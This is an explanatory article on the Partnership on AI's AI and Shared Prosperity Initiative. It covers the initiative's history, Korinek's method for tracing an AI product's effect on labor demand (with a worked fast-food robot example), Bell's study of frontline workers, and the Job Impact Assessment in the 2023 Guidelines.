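# The Partnership on AI's AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative

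## What the initiative was and why it was started

The AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative was a program of the Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit. It studied what companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) owe to the workers whose jobs and wages their products change. Katya Klinova founded the program in June 2020 and led it. She had worked at Google and, at Harvard, had studied how AI might affect growth in poorer countries. Over three years the program produced a research agenda, an economic method for tracing one AI system's effect on labor demand, a study of frontline workers and, in June 2023, its main product, the Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity.

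### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions set up the Partnership in 2016. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported it at the start with multi-year grants, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. It still relies on gifts from foundations and companies, and every for-profit member, or Partner, contributes annually. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024* lists 128 Partners in 16 countries.

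The Partnership studies what its own funders' products may do to workers, which creates an obvious problem of independence. Its rules partly address this. Companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of board seats, the main corporate funding is not tied to specific projects, and directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. But the Partnership has no power over its members. It can bring people together and publish recommendations, which companies are free to ignore. In *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, a brief on the initiative's first three years, Klinova and Bell conceded that groups of this kind "lack regulatory or enforcement ability". They argued that such groups are useful because they can try out voluntary norms, which governments may later write into agreements and law.

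### From the launch to the Guidelines

Klinova announced the initiative on 23 June 2020, in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. She wrote in *What's the responsibility of the AI industry in ensuring that AI serves...* (Klinova, 2020) that the burden of adjusting to new technology falls by default on the people with the fewest resources to bear it. She proposed that developers should instead build AI that raises what workers can earn with the skills they already have.

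A Steering Committee guided the work. It started with 23 people in the fall of 2020, according to the Partnership on AI's *AI, Labor, and the Economy*, and stayed about that size as members came and went. The program's publications all draw on the research of two members, the economists Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Other members worked at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Intel and IBM. Labor representatives included Damon Silvers of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, and Reema Nanavaty of the Self Employed Women's Association, an Indian organization of informal workers. The Ford Foundation's Future of Work(ers) program helped fund the work.

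The committee met nine times between September 2020 and April 2021. In May 2021 its deliberations led to the Partnership on AI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, a document of open questions usually called the Agenda. Klinova and Stephanie Bell, a research fellow at the Partnership, wrote it with three others, including a lawyer at OpenAI, and Korinek helped draft it. The Partnership warned readers not to take the text as the view of any committee member or Partner. Klinova and Bell later recalled that the committee spent its first months on a shared vocabulary, and that agreement came more easily than they had expected, partly because every member already believed in the goal. The members' agreement is therefore little evidence of how a company without that commitment would receive the same proposals.

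Klinova, Bell and Sonam Jindal, a program lead at the Partnership, then wrote the Guidelines. Klinova still held her post on 6 July 2023, when she published a research summary, Klinova (2023), in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*. She later left for the United Nations. The OECD's *Katya Klinova* profile lists her as head of data and AI at Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab. Bell stayed and was the Partnership's chief programs and insights officer by 2025, according to JFF's *Horizons* (2025), a conference program.

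The original program is over, and the Partnership on AI now dates its committee 2020–2023. In 2026 the Partnership started a successor, Shaping Economic Futures in the AI Era, with money from the Heising-Simons Foundation and a new committee. Korinek and Arturo Franco, who is now at the World Bank, are the only members who also served on the old committee. The new program plans around scenarios. At a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026, participants worked through a slow and a fast course of AI progress to 2030. In *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, the Partnership promised to use the results to update the 2023 Guidelines, the original program's main document.

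### Labor demand, complements and so-so technology

The program's reasoning uses a few terms from economics. *Labor demand* is the amount of a given kind of work that employers want to buy at a given wage. If a city's hotels want 1,000 receptionists at $20 an hour, but only 700 at that wage once check-in software arrives, demand for receptionists has fallen. Some receptionists will lose their jobs or accept lower pay to compete for those that remain, and often both happen. Working conditions also tend to get worse, because workers with fewer alternatives have less bargaining power.

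An AI system *complements* a group of workers if demand for them rises when the system gets cheaper, and *substitutes* for them if demand falls. The same system can complement one group and substitute for another. For example, a publisher that starts using cheap machine translation might stop commissioning first drafts from translators, but publish books in twenty languages instead of three and hire more editors to correct them. The software substitutes for the translators and complements the editors. Economists call a technology *labor-saving* if it lowers demand for labor across the whole economy and *labor-using* if it raises it.

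*So-so technology*, a term from Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo, is automation that displaces workers without making production much cheaper. The self-checkout kiosk is the standard example. The store needs fewer cashiers, but customers have to scan the groceries themselves. Prices hardly change, so shoppers have little extra money to spend on other things. A machine that cuts costs steeply also displaces workers, but the savings it passes on create demand for labor elsewhere. The program therefore targeted automation with small gains and large losses, and never opposed automation as such.

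### The argument for steering AI

The initiative started from the premise that people choose the direction of technology. Research money, profits and habit lead inventors to build some machines rather than others. The Agenda gives the example of benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use to measure progress. Many benchmarks compare a system with a human doing the same task, which rewards researchers more for matching people than for helping them. Such research leads naturally to products that replace workers, and an employer who buys one may have had no alternative.

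The historical evidence came from Acemoglu and Restrepo. They found that in the four decades after the Second World War, new technology in the United States created paid tasks for people about as fast as it eliminated existing ones, but in the three decades after 1987 it eliminated tasks faster than it created them. This shows that the balance can shift, but it doesn't show whose decisions shifted it or that one company could shift it back.

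Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, read the record less pessimistically. He discussed the Agenda at an event that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, published as *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. He cited work by David Autor and Anna Salomons in which productivity growth had raised employment overall, even though its direct effect was negative. He had also surveyed AI start-ups about the purpose of their products, and cutting labor costs was not among the top answers. The survey is less reassuring than it looks, because it records what vendors say about their own products. Klinova replied that she was not against automation and that economic conditions had changed since the earlier episodes. Another of Seamans's findings was closer to the program's concern. In high-income occupations, more exposure to AI went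 with faster growth in jobs and wages, while in low-income occupations it went with slower growth in jobs.

The program argued that the market may not choose a good direction for AI, because prices reward efficiency and don't reflect who gains and who loses. By this standard, an innovation that makes a firm's owners $10 million richer and its former employees $9 million poorer is a success. Prices also leave out costs to outsiders, and the Partnership on AI's *AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative* compared this to a factory that doesn't pay for the damage from its carbon emissions.

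Government policy gives employers a further reason to choose machines over workers. In the United States, the effective tax rate on labor is higher than the rate on capital, which includes machines and software. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 105. The worker is cheaper for society. But if the wage is taxed 25 and the machine 5, the employer would pay 125 for the worker and only 110 for the machine, and would buy the machine. Low interest rates also favor machines by making them cheaper to finance.

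The development economist Lant Pritchett, on whom the program relied, argues that barriers to migration have a similar effect. They keep labor scarce in rich countries, where most automation is invented, so firms there pay for inventions that save labor. Once the software exists, copying it costs almost nothing, and it spreads to countries with millions of people looking for work. In the GovAI talk, Klinova showed a photograph of self-order kiosks in a fast-food restaurant in South Africa, where unemployment had stood at 29 percent even before the pandemic. The photograph illustrates the spillover, but it is only one example, and Klinova said that no data measured how large the spillover was.

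The Partnership therefore concluded that AI companies bear part of the responsibility. The usual remedies leave it to others to adjust, with workers retraining, schools teaching new skills, and governments compensating the losers. Klinova argued that retraining won't solve the problem if the total number of good jobs is shrinking. Compensation may work inside a rich country, but no mechanism exists to tax AI profits in California and pay displaced workers in Johannesburg. The conclusion about company responsibility is the step that follows least directly from the rest of the argument. If taxes and borders distort the choice of technology, the most direct remedy is to change them, and a company that passes up profitable automation on its own may lose business to a rival that does not.

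### Why companies, and why measurement

The Partnership on AI gave four reasons for addressing companies. Private firms develop most of the AI that people encounter. Many developers want to do good and have asked for ways to think about their effect on workers. Companies operate across borders, while a government mostly looks after its own population. Finally, few researchers had studied what firms should do, though many were already working on public policy. The Partnership also appealed to companies' self-interest, suggesting that they could recruit more easily and prepare early for future disclosure rules. It cited a British survey in which more than a quarter of tech workers had seen decisions they thought could harm people or society. Of those workers, 18 percent had left their companies as a result.

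The Partnership said the initiative should not replace or delay regulation. It wrote that "private sector actors should not be deciding the global economic future" and that this was a matter for democracy. But it argued that companies were making decisions with economic consequences every day, with or without a law, and had no guidance on how to make them.

The main thing missing was a way to measure how AI products affect workers. In an October 2019 talk, Acemoglu compared the problem to greenhouse gas emissions, which firms could not promise to cut until somebody had worked out how to count them, and the initiative adopted the comparison. Without a measure, any vendor can call its product "worker-augmenting", meaning that it raises what a worker gets done in an hour. The term covers both a tool that helps a nurse read scans and one that tracks a warehouse worker's movements and cuts out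 the breaks. A firm that builds the first kind of tool has no way to prove that it differs from the second.

The analogy with carbon emissions is limited because jobs are not interchangeable. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a company can add up its emissions and offset them with cuts elsewhere. But ten new engineering jobs in Seattle do nothing for ten clerks laid off in Manila, and the Partnership itself insisted on counting effects separately by skill, place, race and gender. Seamans also pointed out that measuring something is much harder than calling it measurable.

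### What the Agenda asked for and what came of it

The Agenda's central proposal was that AI companies adopt *shared prosperity targets*, which the Partnership on AI's *PAI Launches New Phase of Cooperative Initiative to Share Prosperity of AI* described as verifiable commitments modeled on carbon neutrality. A company would commit to being "good jobs positive", meaning that it would help create more good jobs than it destroyed. The definition would be public, and outsiders could check whether the company was making progress. The Partnership did not claim to know how to write such targets, and most of the Agenda consists of questions to settle first. The program worked through several of them over the next two years.

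One question was how to estimate a single product's effect on labor demand, including effects on suppliers, competitors and customers. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) provided a framework for this the same month. Another question was which aspects of job quality matter most to workers. Bell studied this in an international project in which workers who already used AI kept journals and gave interviews, as the Partnership on AI's *What Workers Say About Workplace AI* describes. The Agenda had also pointed out that a company's figures look better than they should if it leaves out the low-paid contractors who label its data. Separate work on data enrichment, the labeling and checking of the data behind AI systems, covered these contractors in a June 2021 white paper and in 2024 guidance for dealing with vendors.

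The Partnership on AI published its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) in response to a request for ready-made, practical steps that companies could take. The *Guidelines* contain a procedure for checking an AI system for signs of benefit or harm to workers, and recommended practices for the organizations that make and use such systems. They define AI's impact on *shared prosperity* as its effect on the availability and quality of formal-sector jobs across skill, demographic and geographic groups. This definition excludes basic income and other forms of redistribution, which the Partnership said might matter a great deal in the longer term but left out of this version.

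The initiative never produced the targets. The Guidelines ask companies to commit publicly to identifying, disclosing and mitigating severe risks to the labor market, but they set no number of jobs or share of income that a company must reach, and no threshold for calling a product "good jobs positive". The carbon analogy had implied a quantity that outsiders could check, but the Guidelines gave companies in 2023 a structured way of asking questions about a product.

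## Tracing one AI system's effect on the demand for labor

Klinova and Korinek's 2021 framework is a list of seven questions that someone with no training in economics can answer. In *How innovation affects labor markets*, Korinek (2022) turned the list into equations that a company can fill in, largely with figures its accounting and planning departments already collect.

### Why augmenting workers is not enough

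Klinova and Korinek pointed out that a product that augments workers can still eliminate some of their jobs. Suppose new software lets each employee produce 10 percent more per hour. The firm can then make the same amount with about 9 percent fewer people, since 1 divided by 1.1 is 0.91 (the paper rounds the cut to 10 percent). If the firm can't sell more than before, it no longer needs the extra workers. If it lowers its price and customers buy a lot more, it may keep everyone or even hire.

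The result depends on *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. In the simplest case, wages are the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers. With an elasticity of 1, sales rise 10 percent and the workforce stays the same size. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise 21 percent and the firm needs 10 percent more workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise about 5 percent and the firm needs about 5 percent fewer workers. Groceries have a low elasticity because households don't eat much more when food gets cheaper.

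Real productivity gains can be larger than in this example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI raised productivity by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. If a whole job sped up by that much, sales would have to grow by the same percentage to keep employment level. With flat sales, the firm would need 13 to 23 percent fewer workers.

An AI system can also change the value of a worker's skill. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) divided technological change into five kinds, including labor-augmenting technology, and concluded that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Two of the three AI tools they imagined for aircraft maintenance affect skilled workers differently. One guides untrained people through repairs step by step, so that airlines no longer need certified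 mechanics. The other suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still has to judge what to do. Both tools could increase repairs per hour, but the first makes the mechanic's training worthless.

### The seven questions

The 2021 list starts with the workers the system displaces, the workers for whom it creates new demand, and where each group lives. It then covers whether sales will grow and lead to hiring, and what happens at suppliers, competitors, and businesses whose products people use alongside the new one. The last question is how wages adjust.

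Klinova and Korinek applied the questions to customer service chatbots. The displaced workers are support agents, many of them in the United States, India and the Philippines, and most have formal jobs with predictable hours. The new jobs go to engineers, salespeople and product managers. There are fewer of these jobs, because one chatbot company can serve many clients, and most require a degree. Cheaper support may slightly lower the prices a client charges, which helps its other staff, but the client also needs less office space and its competitors may have to cut jobs. The likely result is lower pay for less skilled workers and higher pay for AI engineers. The results for driverless grocery delivery were similar but somewhat better, since some of the displaced drivers could find work packing orders in stores.

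These answers show whether demand for each group's labor rises or falls, but not by how much. A small gain for engineers and a large loss for support agents therefore look much the same as a large gain and a small loss. Korinek's equations address this problem.

### The five channels, worked through

Korinek sorted the effects of an innovation into five channels and calculated each one for an invented fast-food chain. The chain sells 8 billion items a year at $1 each. It employs 200,000 unskilled restaurant workers at $20,000 a year and 2,000 college-educated headquarters staff at $100,000. It also spends $1 billion on food and $2 billion on its restaurants, which leaves a profit of $800 million. The chain then installs robots that take over part of the burger-flipping.

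The *direct effect* is the change in the number of workers the company needs to produce the same output, which it can find in its own staffing plans. The robots replace 10 percent of the restaurant workers, or 20,000 people, and the chain hires 500 more skilled staff to develop and maintain them. The chain pays $400 million less in wages at its restaurants and $50 million more at headquarters, so profit rises to $1,150 million.

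The *demand effect* comes from selling more at a lower price. To estimate it, the company needs its planned price change, its demand elasticity and the number of workers it takes to produce one more unit. The formula is a first-order approximation, meaning that it is accurate for small changes:

ΔC/C ≈ −ε × ΔP/P

Here C is the quantity the company sells, P is its price and ε is the demand elasticity. Δ means "change in", so ΔP/P is the percentage change in price. The number of new jobs is the extra sales multiplied by the workers needed per extra unit.

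The chain cuts its price by 4 percent and sells 11.1 percent more, which implies an elasticity of about 2.8. It now needs 20,000 more restaurant workers, exactly as many as the robots replaced, so Korinek's assumptions happen to put the chain at its break-even point. The break-even elasticity is well above 1 because wages make up only about half of the chain's revenue, and a 10 percent saving on restaurant labor allows a price cut of only 4 percent. The usual rule that an elasticity above 1 protects jobs is therefore too optimistic for a business with large costs other than wages.

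The *vertical effect* is the change in jobs at suppliers. To estimate it, the company needs to know what it buys and how much labor goes into those purchases. About 46 percent of the money spent on farm products pays for labor, so the chain's $1 billion in food purchases supports about 23,000 farm workers at $20,000 each. Selling 11.1 percent more food adds about 2,600 farm jobs.

The *horizontal effect* is the change in jobs at competitors, and at firms whose products complement the company's own. It requires market data from outside the company:

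ΔY/Y ≈ (η − σ) × λ × ΔP/P

Y is a competitor's output, P is still the innovating company's price, and λ is the innovating company's share of the industry's revenue. η is the percentage by which purchases shift between two firms in the industry when their relative price changes by 1 percent. σ is the same measure for switching between this industry's products and other goods. If customers switch between burger chains more easily than they give up burgers, η is larger than σ and a price cut by the innovating company takes sales from competitors. The formula assumes that competitors leave their prices unchanged.

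The chain has a third of the market, and Korinek assumed that two thirds of its extra sales come from competitors. The competitors lose $593 million in revenue, or 3.7 percent, which corresponds to an η of about 3.7 and a σ of about 0.9. Each million dollars of sales supports 25 jobs in restaurants and almost 3 at suppliers, so about 16,500 unskilled jobs disappear.

The four effects on unskilled jobs are −20,000, +20,000, +2,600 and −16,500, so about 13,900 workers have to find jobs elsewhere in the economy. The *factor reallocation effect* is the resulting change in output and wages. No company can observe this, so Korinek used a standard model of the national economy, in which unskilled workers receive 26 percent of all income and skilled workers 34 percent. The 13,900 workers produce $278 million worth of goods in their new jobs. Subtracting the $50 million worth that the 500 skilled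 workers hired by the chain would have produced in their old jobs, output rises by $228 million.

Wages for unskilled workers fall because employers elsewhere take on the extra workers only at lower pay, which reduces unskilled workers' total pay by $223 million. Most of the people who lose pay have never worked in fast food. Wages for skilled workers rise, and their total pay increases by $105 million. Two of the weights in Korinek's wage equations appear to be swapped. Correcting them changes the unskilled loss to about $219 million and the skilled gain to about $128 million, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

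The example shows why a company's own headcount is a poor measure of its effect on the demand for labor. The chain employs as many restaurant workers as before and 500 more people at headquarters, so it could report that its robots had created jobs. But its competitors employ fewer people, and the wages of unskilled workers fall generally. The price cut only reduces the number of people who have to find other work from 20,000 to 13,900, because most of the new customers come from competitors that use more labor per burger. The owners do well either way, with a profit of $1,172 million with the price cut and $1,150 million without it.

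### Stronger competition and free copying

Korinek ran two variants to see how the market changes the result. In the first, customers switch between chains more easily, and five sixths of the extra sales, rather than two thirds, come from competitors. In the second, the law lets every competitor copy the robots for free, and all of them cut jobs and prices in the same proportions.

| Change in unskilled jobs | Basic case | More switching between chains | Free copying |
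|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −20,000 | −20,000 | −60,000 |
| Demand | +20,000 | +20,000 | +21,600 |
| Vertical | +2,600 | +2,600 | +2,800 |
| Horizontal | −16,500 | −20,600 | none |
| Workers to absorb elsewhere | 13,900 | about 18,000 | 35,600 |

The first variant keeps the innovating chain's total sales the same and changes only where they come from. Korinek noted that competition could also increase the chain's sales, in which case more hiring at the chain would offset most of the additional losses at competitors.

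In the second variant, no chain gains an advantage over the others, so sales grow only to the extent that people eat more fast food. Korinek assumed an elasticity of 1 for the whole industry, which means 4 percent more sales. He compared the loss of 35,600 jobs with the 16,500 lost in the basic case, but the second figure covers only competitors. The total loss in the basic case is 13,900, so free copying makes the loss about 2.6 times as large, rather than twice. The loss still grows slightly less than the number of robots, since three times as many restaurants now use them.

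### How reliable the estimates are

The result depends mostly on elasticities, which Korinek chose himself in the fast-food example. In the free-copying variant, fast-food sales would have to rise by almost 10 percent, not 4 percent, to prevent any loss of unskilled jobs, which would require an industry elasticity of about 2.5. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) shows how much can depend on the elasticity. In its simulated labor market, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity was 1.5, by 0.7 points when it was 4 and by 0.3 points when it was 8, although AI did about a third of the work in each case. At the lowest elasticity, most of the job loss came from firms hiring fewer people, so a company that counted only its layoffs would have missed most of it.

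A company that picks its own elasticity can therefore get the answer it wants. In *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, Klinova and Bell proposed a law requiring AI companies to measure and disclose their effect on jobs. Disclosure would let outsiders challenge the assumptions, but they would need market data to improve them.

General-purpose systems are harder to assess than a burger robot. The chain knows what its robots do and where it will put them, but the developer of a language model doesn't know what thousands of customers will do with it. Klinova described several sources of this uncertainty in a draft handbook chapter. Basic research can lead both to products that help workers and to products that replace them. The same product can do either, depending on where people use it. A self-driving vehicle replaces drivers on ordinary roads, but it can take people to places too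 dangerous for a human driver. Indirect effects elsewhere in the economy are hard to predict, and nobody can observe what inventors would have built instead.

Klinova and Korinek accepted that the uncertainty was large. They suggested giving less weight to less certain effects, and argued that developers should still think about the consequences. They compared the problem to climate change, where people can act responsibly without knowing exactly how much damage each ton of waste does. When Seamans raised the difficulty of measurement at the GovAI event, Klinova agreed and said the aim was to find a proxy good enough to tell whether a product was likely to displace workers. These are good reasons to attempt an estimate, even though it may be inaccurate.

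Korinek also recommended caution when a company uses the method to predict effects rather than review them afterwards. A company that wants to avoid hurting workers should count possible losses more heavily than possible gains. It would then treat a product that was equally likely to create or destroy 10,000 jobs as harmful, even though the average effect is zero.

A company that can't estimate all five channels may still learn something from general properties of the technology. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) identified three that matter for workers: how well the technology complements labor, how much the affected workers earn compared with others, and what share of the product's cost goes to labor. They also found that steering technology does more good where social safety nets work badly.

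The method doesn't measure job quality either. Klinova and Korinek gave the example of an AI system that replaces 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million jobs that pay the same but are insecure or dehumanizing. Their method would count this as a large gain. They replied that work is the main source of income for most people, and that workers in demand can bargain for better conditions. The second argument is weaker when the technology itself reduces their bargaining power. Klinova explained that an employer who can't see how hard people work has a reason to motivate them with bonuses and decent treatment. Monitoring software removes that reason, so conditions can get worse even if the employer wants just as many workers. The Partnership on AI added job quality to the 2023 Guidelines, which also don't allow one group's gains to offset another's losses.

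### The cost of changing jobs

The fast-food calculation compares the economy before the robots with the economy after everyone has found new work, and leaves out the period in between. Korinek gave a separate formula for the cost of that period:

T = w × U / (γ + r)

T is the total cost in today's money, w is the yearly wage, r is the interest rate, and U is the number of workers who have to find new jobs. γ is the rate at which these workers find jobs. If γ is 1 per year, they are out of work for a year on average.

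Korinek didn't apply the formula to the fast-food chain, but with 13,900 workers earning $20,000 a year and an interest rate of 5 percent, it gives a cost of about $136 million if the average search takes six months and about $265 million if it takes a year. The second figure is larger than a full year's gain in output. Unlike the cost, the gain recurs every year, but the people who pay the cost may never share in the gain.

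New jobs may also arrive later than the losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes existing production cheaper and makes more new projects worth starting. In the model, job losses come first because the new projects add to production only once their founders have developed and completed them.

Evidence from earlier technologies suggests that the losses can last even when demand for an occupation grows. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) compares the text of important American patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, then follows individual workers through Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016. It classes a technology as labor-saving for an occupation if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and as labor-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine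 ones. Labor-augmenting in this sense isn't quite the same as raising output per hour, but the group results fit the labels. The figures below compare workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to a technology with workers at the median.

Labor-saving technology reduced the total pay of the exposed group by 4.6 percent over ten years. Workers who already held the jobs earned 2.2 to 2.9 percent less over the next five years. The effect was similar for young and old, and for people with and without a college degree. About half of this drop in earnings came from a higher risk of losing a job, so a minority of workers had large losses and many others had little or none.

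Labor-augmenting technology raised the group's total pay by 9.1 percent over ten years, mostly because employment grew. But workers who already held the jobs earned 1 to 1.7 percent less over five years, while new entrants gained 2.4 to 4.1 percent compared with similar existing workers. The best-paid 5 percent within an occupation and industry lost the most, at 4.6 percent. Kogan and colleagues attributed this to technology-specific skills, because people who are very good with the old tools lose their advantage when new ones arrive. They were cautious about the result for new entrants because the sample was small and those workers had chosen to move into the jobs.

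The study also supports Korinek's decision to count indirect effects. With the direct effect on their own tasks held constant, workers in industries with more innovation of either kind earned about 2.5 percent more over five years for each standard deviation of additional exposure. Counting only the workers whose tasks a technology affects would therefore overstate its harm.

The results for existing workers are harder to fit into the method. In the fast-food example, all unskilled workers are interchangeable and earn the same wage, so a technology that raised the group's total pay would count as good for them even if experienced workers lost money. The model allows users to divide workers into as many groups as they like, so a company could enter experienced employees and new hires separately. But it would need estimates of how the technology changes each group's pay, which its accounts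 do not contain.

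## How the Job Impact Assessment works

The Job Impact Assessment is the checklist at the center of the 2023 Guidelines. It covers jobs and pay, as well as job quality, which Korinek's method leaves out. The Partnership relied heavily on Bell's research for the job quality section.

### Bell's study of frontline workers

*AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022) covers customer service agents in India, data annotators in a sub-Saharan African country and warehouse workers in the United States. Annotators outline and label objects in images and videos, which developers then use to train AI models. Between November 2021 and March 2022, 78 people kept journals about how AI had changed their work, and Bell's team interviewed 47 of them over video.

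| Group | Journals | Interviews | How Bell reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agents, India | 20 | 11 | Professional recruiter |
| Data annotators, sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 28 | Their employer |
| Warehouse workers, United States | 17 | 8 | Professional recruiter |

The annotators' employer, which had developed the software they used, forwarded Bell's invitation to them. To protect the annotators, Bell had the invitation sent to their private email addresses and told the company only about general themes. Most annotators spoke in small groups of colleagues, while those with supervisory duties had separate interviews. Bell decided against recruiting through unions, partly because few exist in these occupations in poorer countries.

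Bell sorted the answers into five themes. One was that managers' decisions largely determine how AI affects workers. For example, the Indian agents used software that monitored their calls and prompted them to slow down or speak more quietly. Some employers treated these prompts as optional, and others expected agents to follow them. Agents who could use their own judgment felt more in control of the service they gave.

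Workers also valued some of the tools. Automatic call logging reduced the strain on agents' eyes and wrists, and robots spared some warehouse workers 10 or 20 miles of walking a day. Many of the harms were familiar from older technology. One American warehouse worker described software that timed her from the moment she clocked in, including bathroom trips. Her employer often fired people who fell behind, so she and her colleagues gave up safe lifting techniques to keep pace.

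The remaining themes were the loss of skilled work and the lack of influence over new tools. At all three sites, most workers agreed that AI had made their jobs less intellectually challenging. Bell found that employers missed useful ideas because they consulted workers too late or too narrowly. One annotator wanted to set the software's mistakes aside and correct them in one batch, but never told the managers, because the job was to make the tool more effective, not to redesign the workflow.

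The finding that most influenced the Guidelines concerns *core tasks*, which are central to a job's output and to the worker's pride in it. In an interview with the Partnership on AI, Bell explained that workers liked tools that helped them do their core tasks faster or more accurately, but liked tools less the more they intruded on the satisfying parts of the job. The annotators fit this pattern only partly. Their software took over most of the outlining, which some of them had regarded as a craft, and several complained that they now cleaned up after an algorithm. But a strong majority still preferred working with the software because it was quicker and less tedious. The Partnership also cited a separate study by Valentine and Hinds for the link between automating core tasks and lower job satisfaction.

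The study had 78 volunteers and no comparison group, so it can show which harms occur but not how common they are. More than half of the participants worked for the one African company. Their job included testing the company's tools, and they didn't have their colleagues' strict targets, which probably made them more favorable to the software. Bell looked only at tools that workers could see in use, so the signals about hiring and wage-setting depend on other research. The fieldwork ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

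### The steps of the assessment

An assessor starts by going through all 10 signals of opportunity and all 18 signals of risk, recording whether each is present, absent or not applicable and explaining each answer. The Partnership on AI tells assessors to mark a signal as present if they think there is any chance at all of the benefit or harm, or if they are unsure.

The assessor then writes down who gains and who loses, by skill, place and demographic group, and whether this is likely to change while the system is in use. If a tool makes managers prouder of their work but puts their staff under more stress, the staff's interests count for more, because staff have less power over the decision. The Partnership gave no standard method for this step because the details vary too much between cases. The assessor then repeats the whole process for upstream and downstream markets, to catch effects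 on suppliers, competitors and clients.

Finally, the company plans a mitigation for each risk, starting with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. The company can remove the risk, reduce it, or compensate the people harmed. If no effective mitigation exists, the Partnership considers this a strong argument for changing the plans.

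Companies should repeat the assessment as they develop and use the system. They should involve outside experts and affected workers, including people who may want such a job in the future, and pay contributors from outside the company. The assessment assumes that the system works as intended, and a separate exercise covers misuse and malfunctions.

### What the 28 signals detect

Four of the opportunity signals indicate gains in income or in the demand for labor: large and widespread benefits, higher productivity, new paid tasks, and a stable or growing share of revenue for workers. Another three concern who can get work. An assessor checks whether the system suits countries with plenty of labor and little capital, whether it opens formal jobs to people who rarely get them, such as people with disabilities, and whether it lets many workers earn a living rather than a few stars. Recorded music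 favored a few stars because a musician can reach one more listener without doing any more work. The last three signals depend on whether workers asked for the system, whether they had a say at every stage of its development, and whether its makers meant it to improve workers' jobs.

Five of the risk signals concern how work and market power are distributed. A system may eliminate core tasks, shift tasks to worse-paid or less secure jobs, change the skills a job requires, take jobs away from places that have few others, or concentrate a market in fewer companies. Two others apply when a system relies on poorly treated contract labor or on data that people supplied without consent or payment. Three more concern an employer's power over individuals and apply to software that predicts the lowest wage a person will accept, influences hiring and pay decisions, or discriminates.

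The largest group has eight signals and deals with the working day. It includes faster work without better tools, unpredictable schedules, shorter breaks, harder tasks, detailed monitoring, and loss of autonomy, mentoring and job satisfaction.

### Thresholds and exceptions

Only the signal for core tasks has a numerical threshold. The assessor estimates what share of a job's tasks the system will eliminate, and weights each task by its importance for the final output:

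E = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, sᵢ is the share of that task that the system takes over, and E is the total share of the job that disappears. The weights add up to 100 percent. The Partnership on AI considers a value of E above 10 percent large enough to need attention. It doesn't explain why it chose 10 percent or how to set the weights.

A productivity gain doesn't always count as an opportunity. The assessor must mark the signal as absent if the gain is very small, as with so-so technology, or if the company keeps it instead of offering lower prices or better products. The same applies if the gain comes mainly from making people work harder. Similarly, a new safety tool doesn't count as an improvement in job quality if the company needs it only to repair the harm from an earlier AI system, such as one that set dangerously high targets.

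The workers' share of revenue is the percentage of its revenue that an organization spends on wages and benefits for everyone except top executives. The Partnership regards a constant or rising share as a very strong sign that the system will advance shared prosperity, and a falling share as a very strong sign of harm. A company can maintain the share through higher wages, more paid leave or a shorter week at the same pay.

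This measure can reveal losses that a headcount misses. After the robots and the price cut, Korinek's fast-food chain had slightly more employees, but its wage bill had fallen from 52.5 percent of revenue to 49.8 percent. But a falling share is not one of the 18 risk signals, so an assessor would only mark the opportunity as absent. Companies have to plan mitigations only for risks, so a company could ignore a falling share, one of the tool's strongest warnings, and still follow the procedure.

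### A constructed example: call-center software

In this invented example, a call center in a provincial city in the Philippines serves an American retailer. Its managers want to install software that answers simple requests, such as questions about delivery dates, and drafts replies for the agents in harder cases. The Indian agents in Bell's study worked with similar tools, a chatbot for straightforward inquiries and software that suggested reply templates.

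The assessor divides the agents' job into five tasks and estimates how much of each the software will take over.

| Task | Weight | Share taken over | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering simple requests | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Finding the cause of harder problems | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Writing replies in harder cases | 15% | one third | 5% |
| Calming angry customers | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Recording the case | 10% | 0 | 0 |
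| **Total** | **100%** | | **17%** |

At 17 percent, the core-task signal is present. Another assessor might give simple requests a weight of only 10 percent and treat the drafts as help, since an agent still has to check every one. The total would then be 6 percent, below the threshold. If the two assessors couldn't agree, they would count the signal as present under the rule for doubtful cases.

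The work would also become harder, a risk the Partnership on AI illustrates with a call center. Suppose half of all requests are simple and the software answers 60 percent of those. Agents then handle 70 of every 100 requests, and 50 of those are hard, so the share of hard requests in their work rises from 50 to 71 percent. New agents lose the easy requests on which they used to learn. Customers who use the chatbot do part of the work themselves, which counts as a shift to unpaid labor. If the vendor trained the software on recordings of agents without their consent, that is another signal, and so is having few comparable employers in the city.

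The opportunities include faster answers for customers, and the drafts may help people with weaker English get a job at the call center. Higher productivity counts as an opportunity only if the call center shares the savings with the retailer and the gain doesn't come mainly from pushing the agents harder. The managers chose the software without consulting the agents, so the signals for worker involvement are absent. Several of the agents in Bell's study had instead wanted a warning before an angry customer came on the line.

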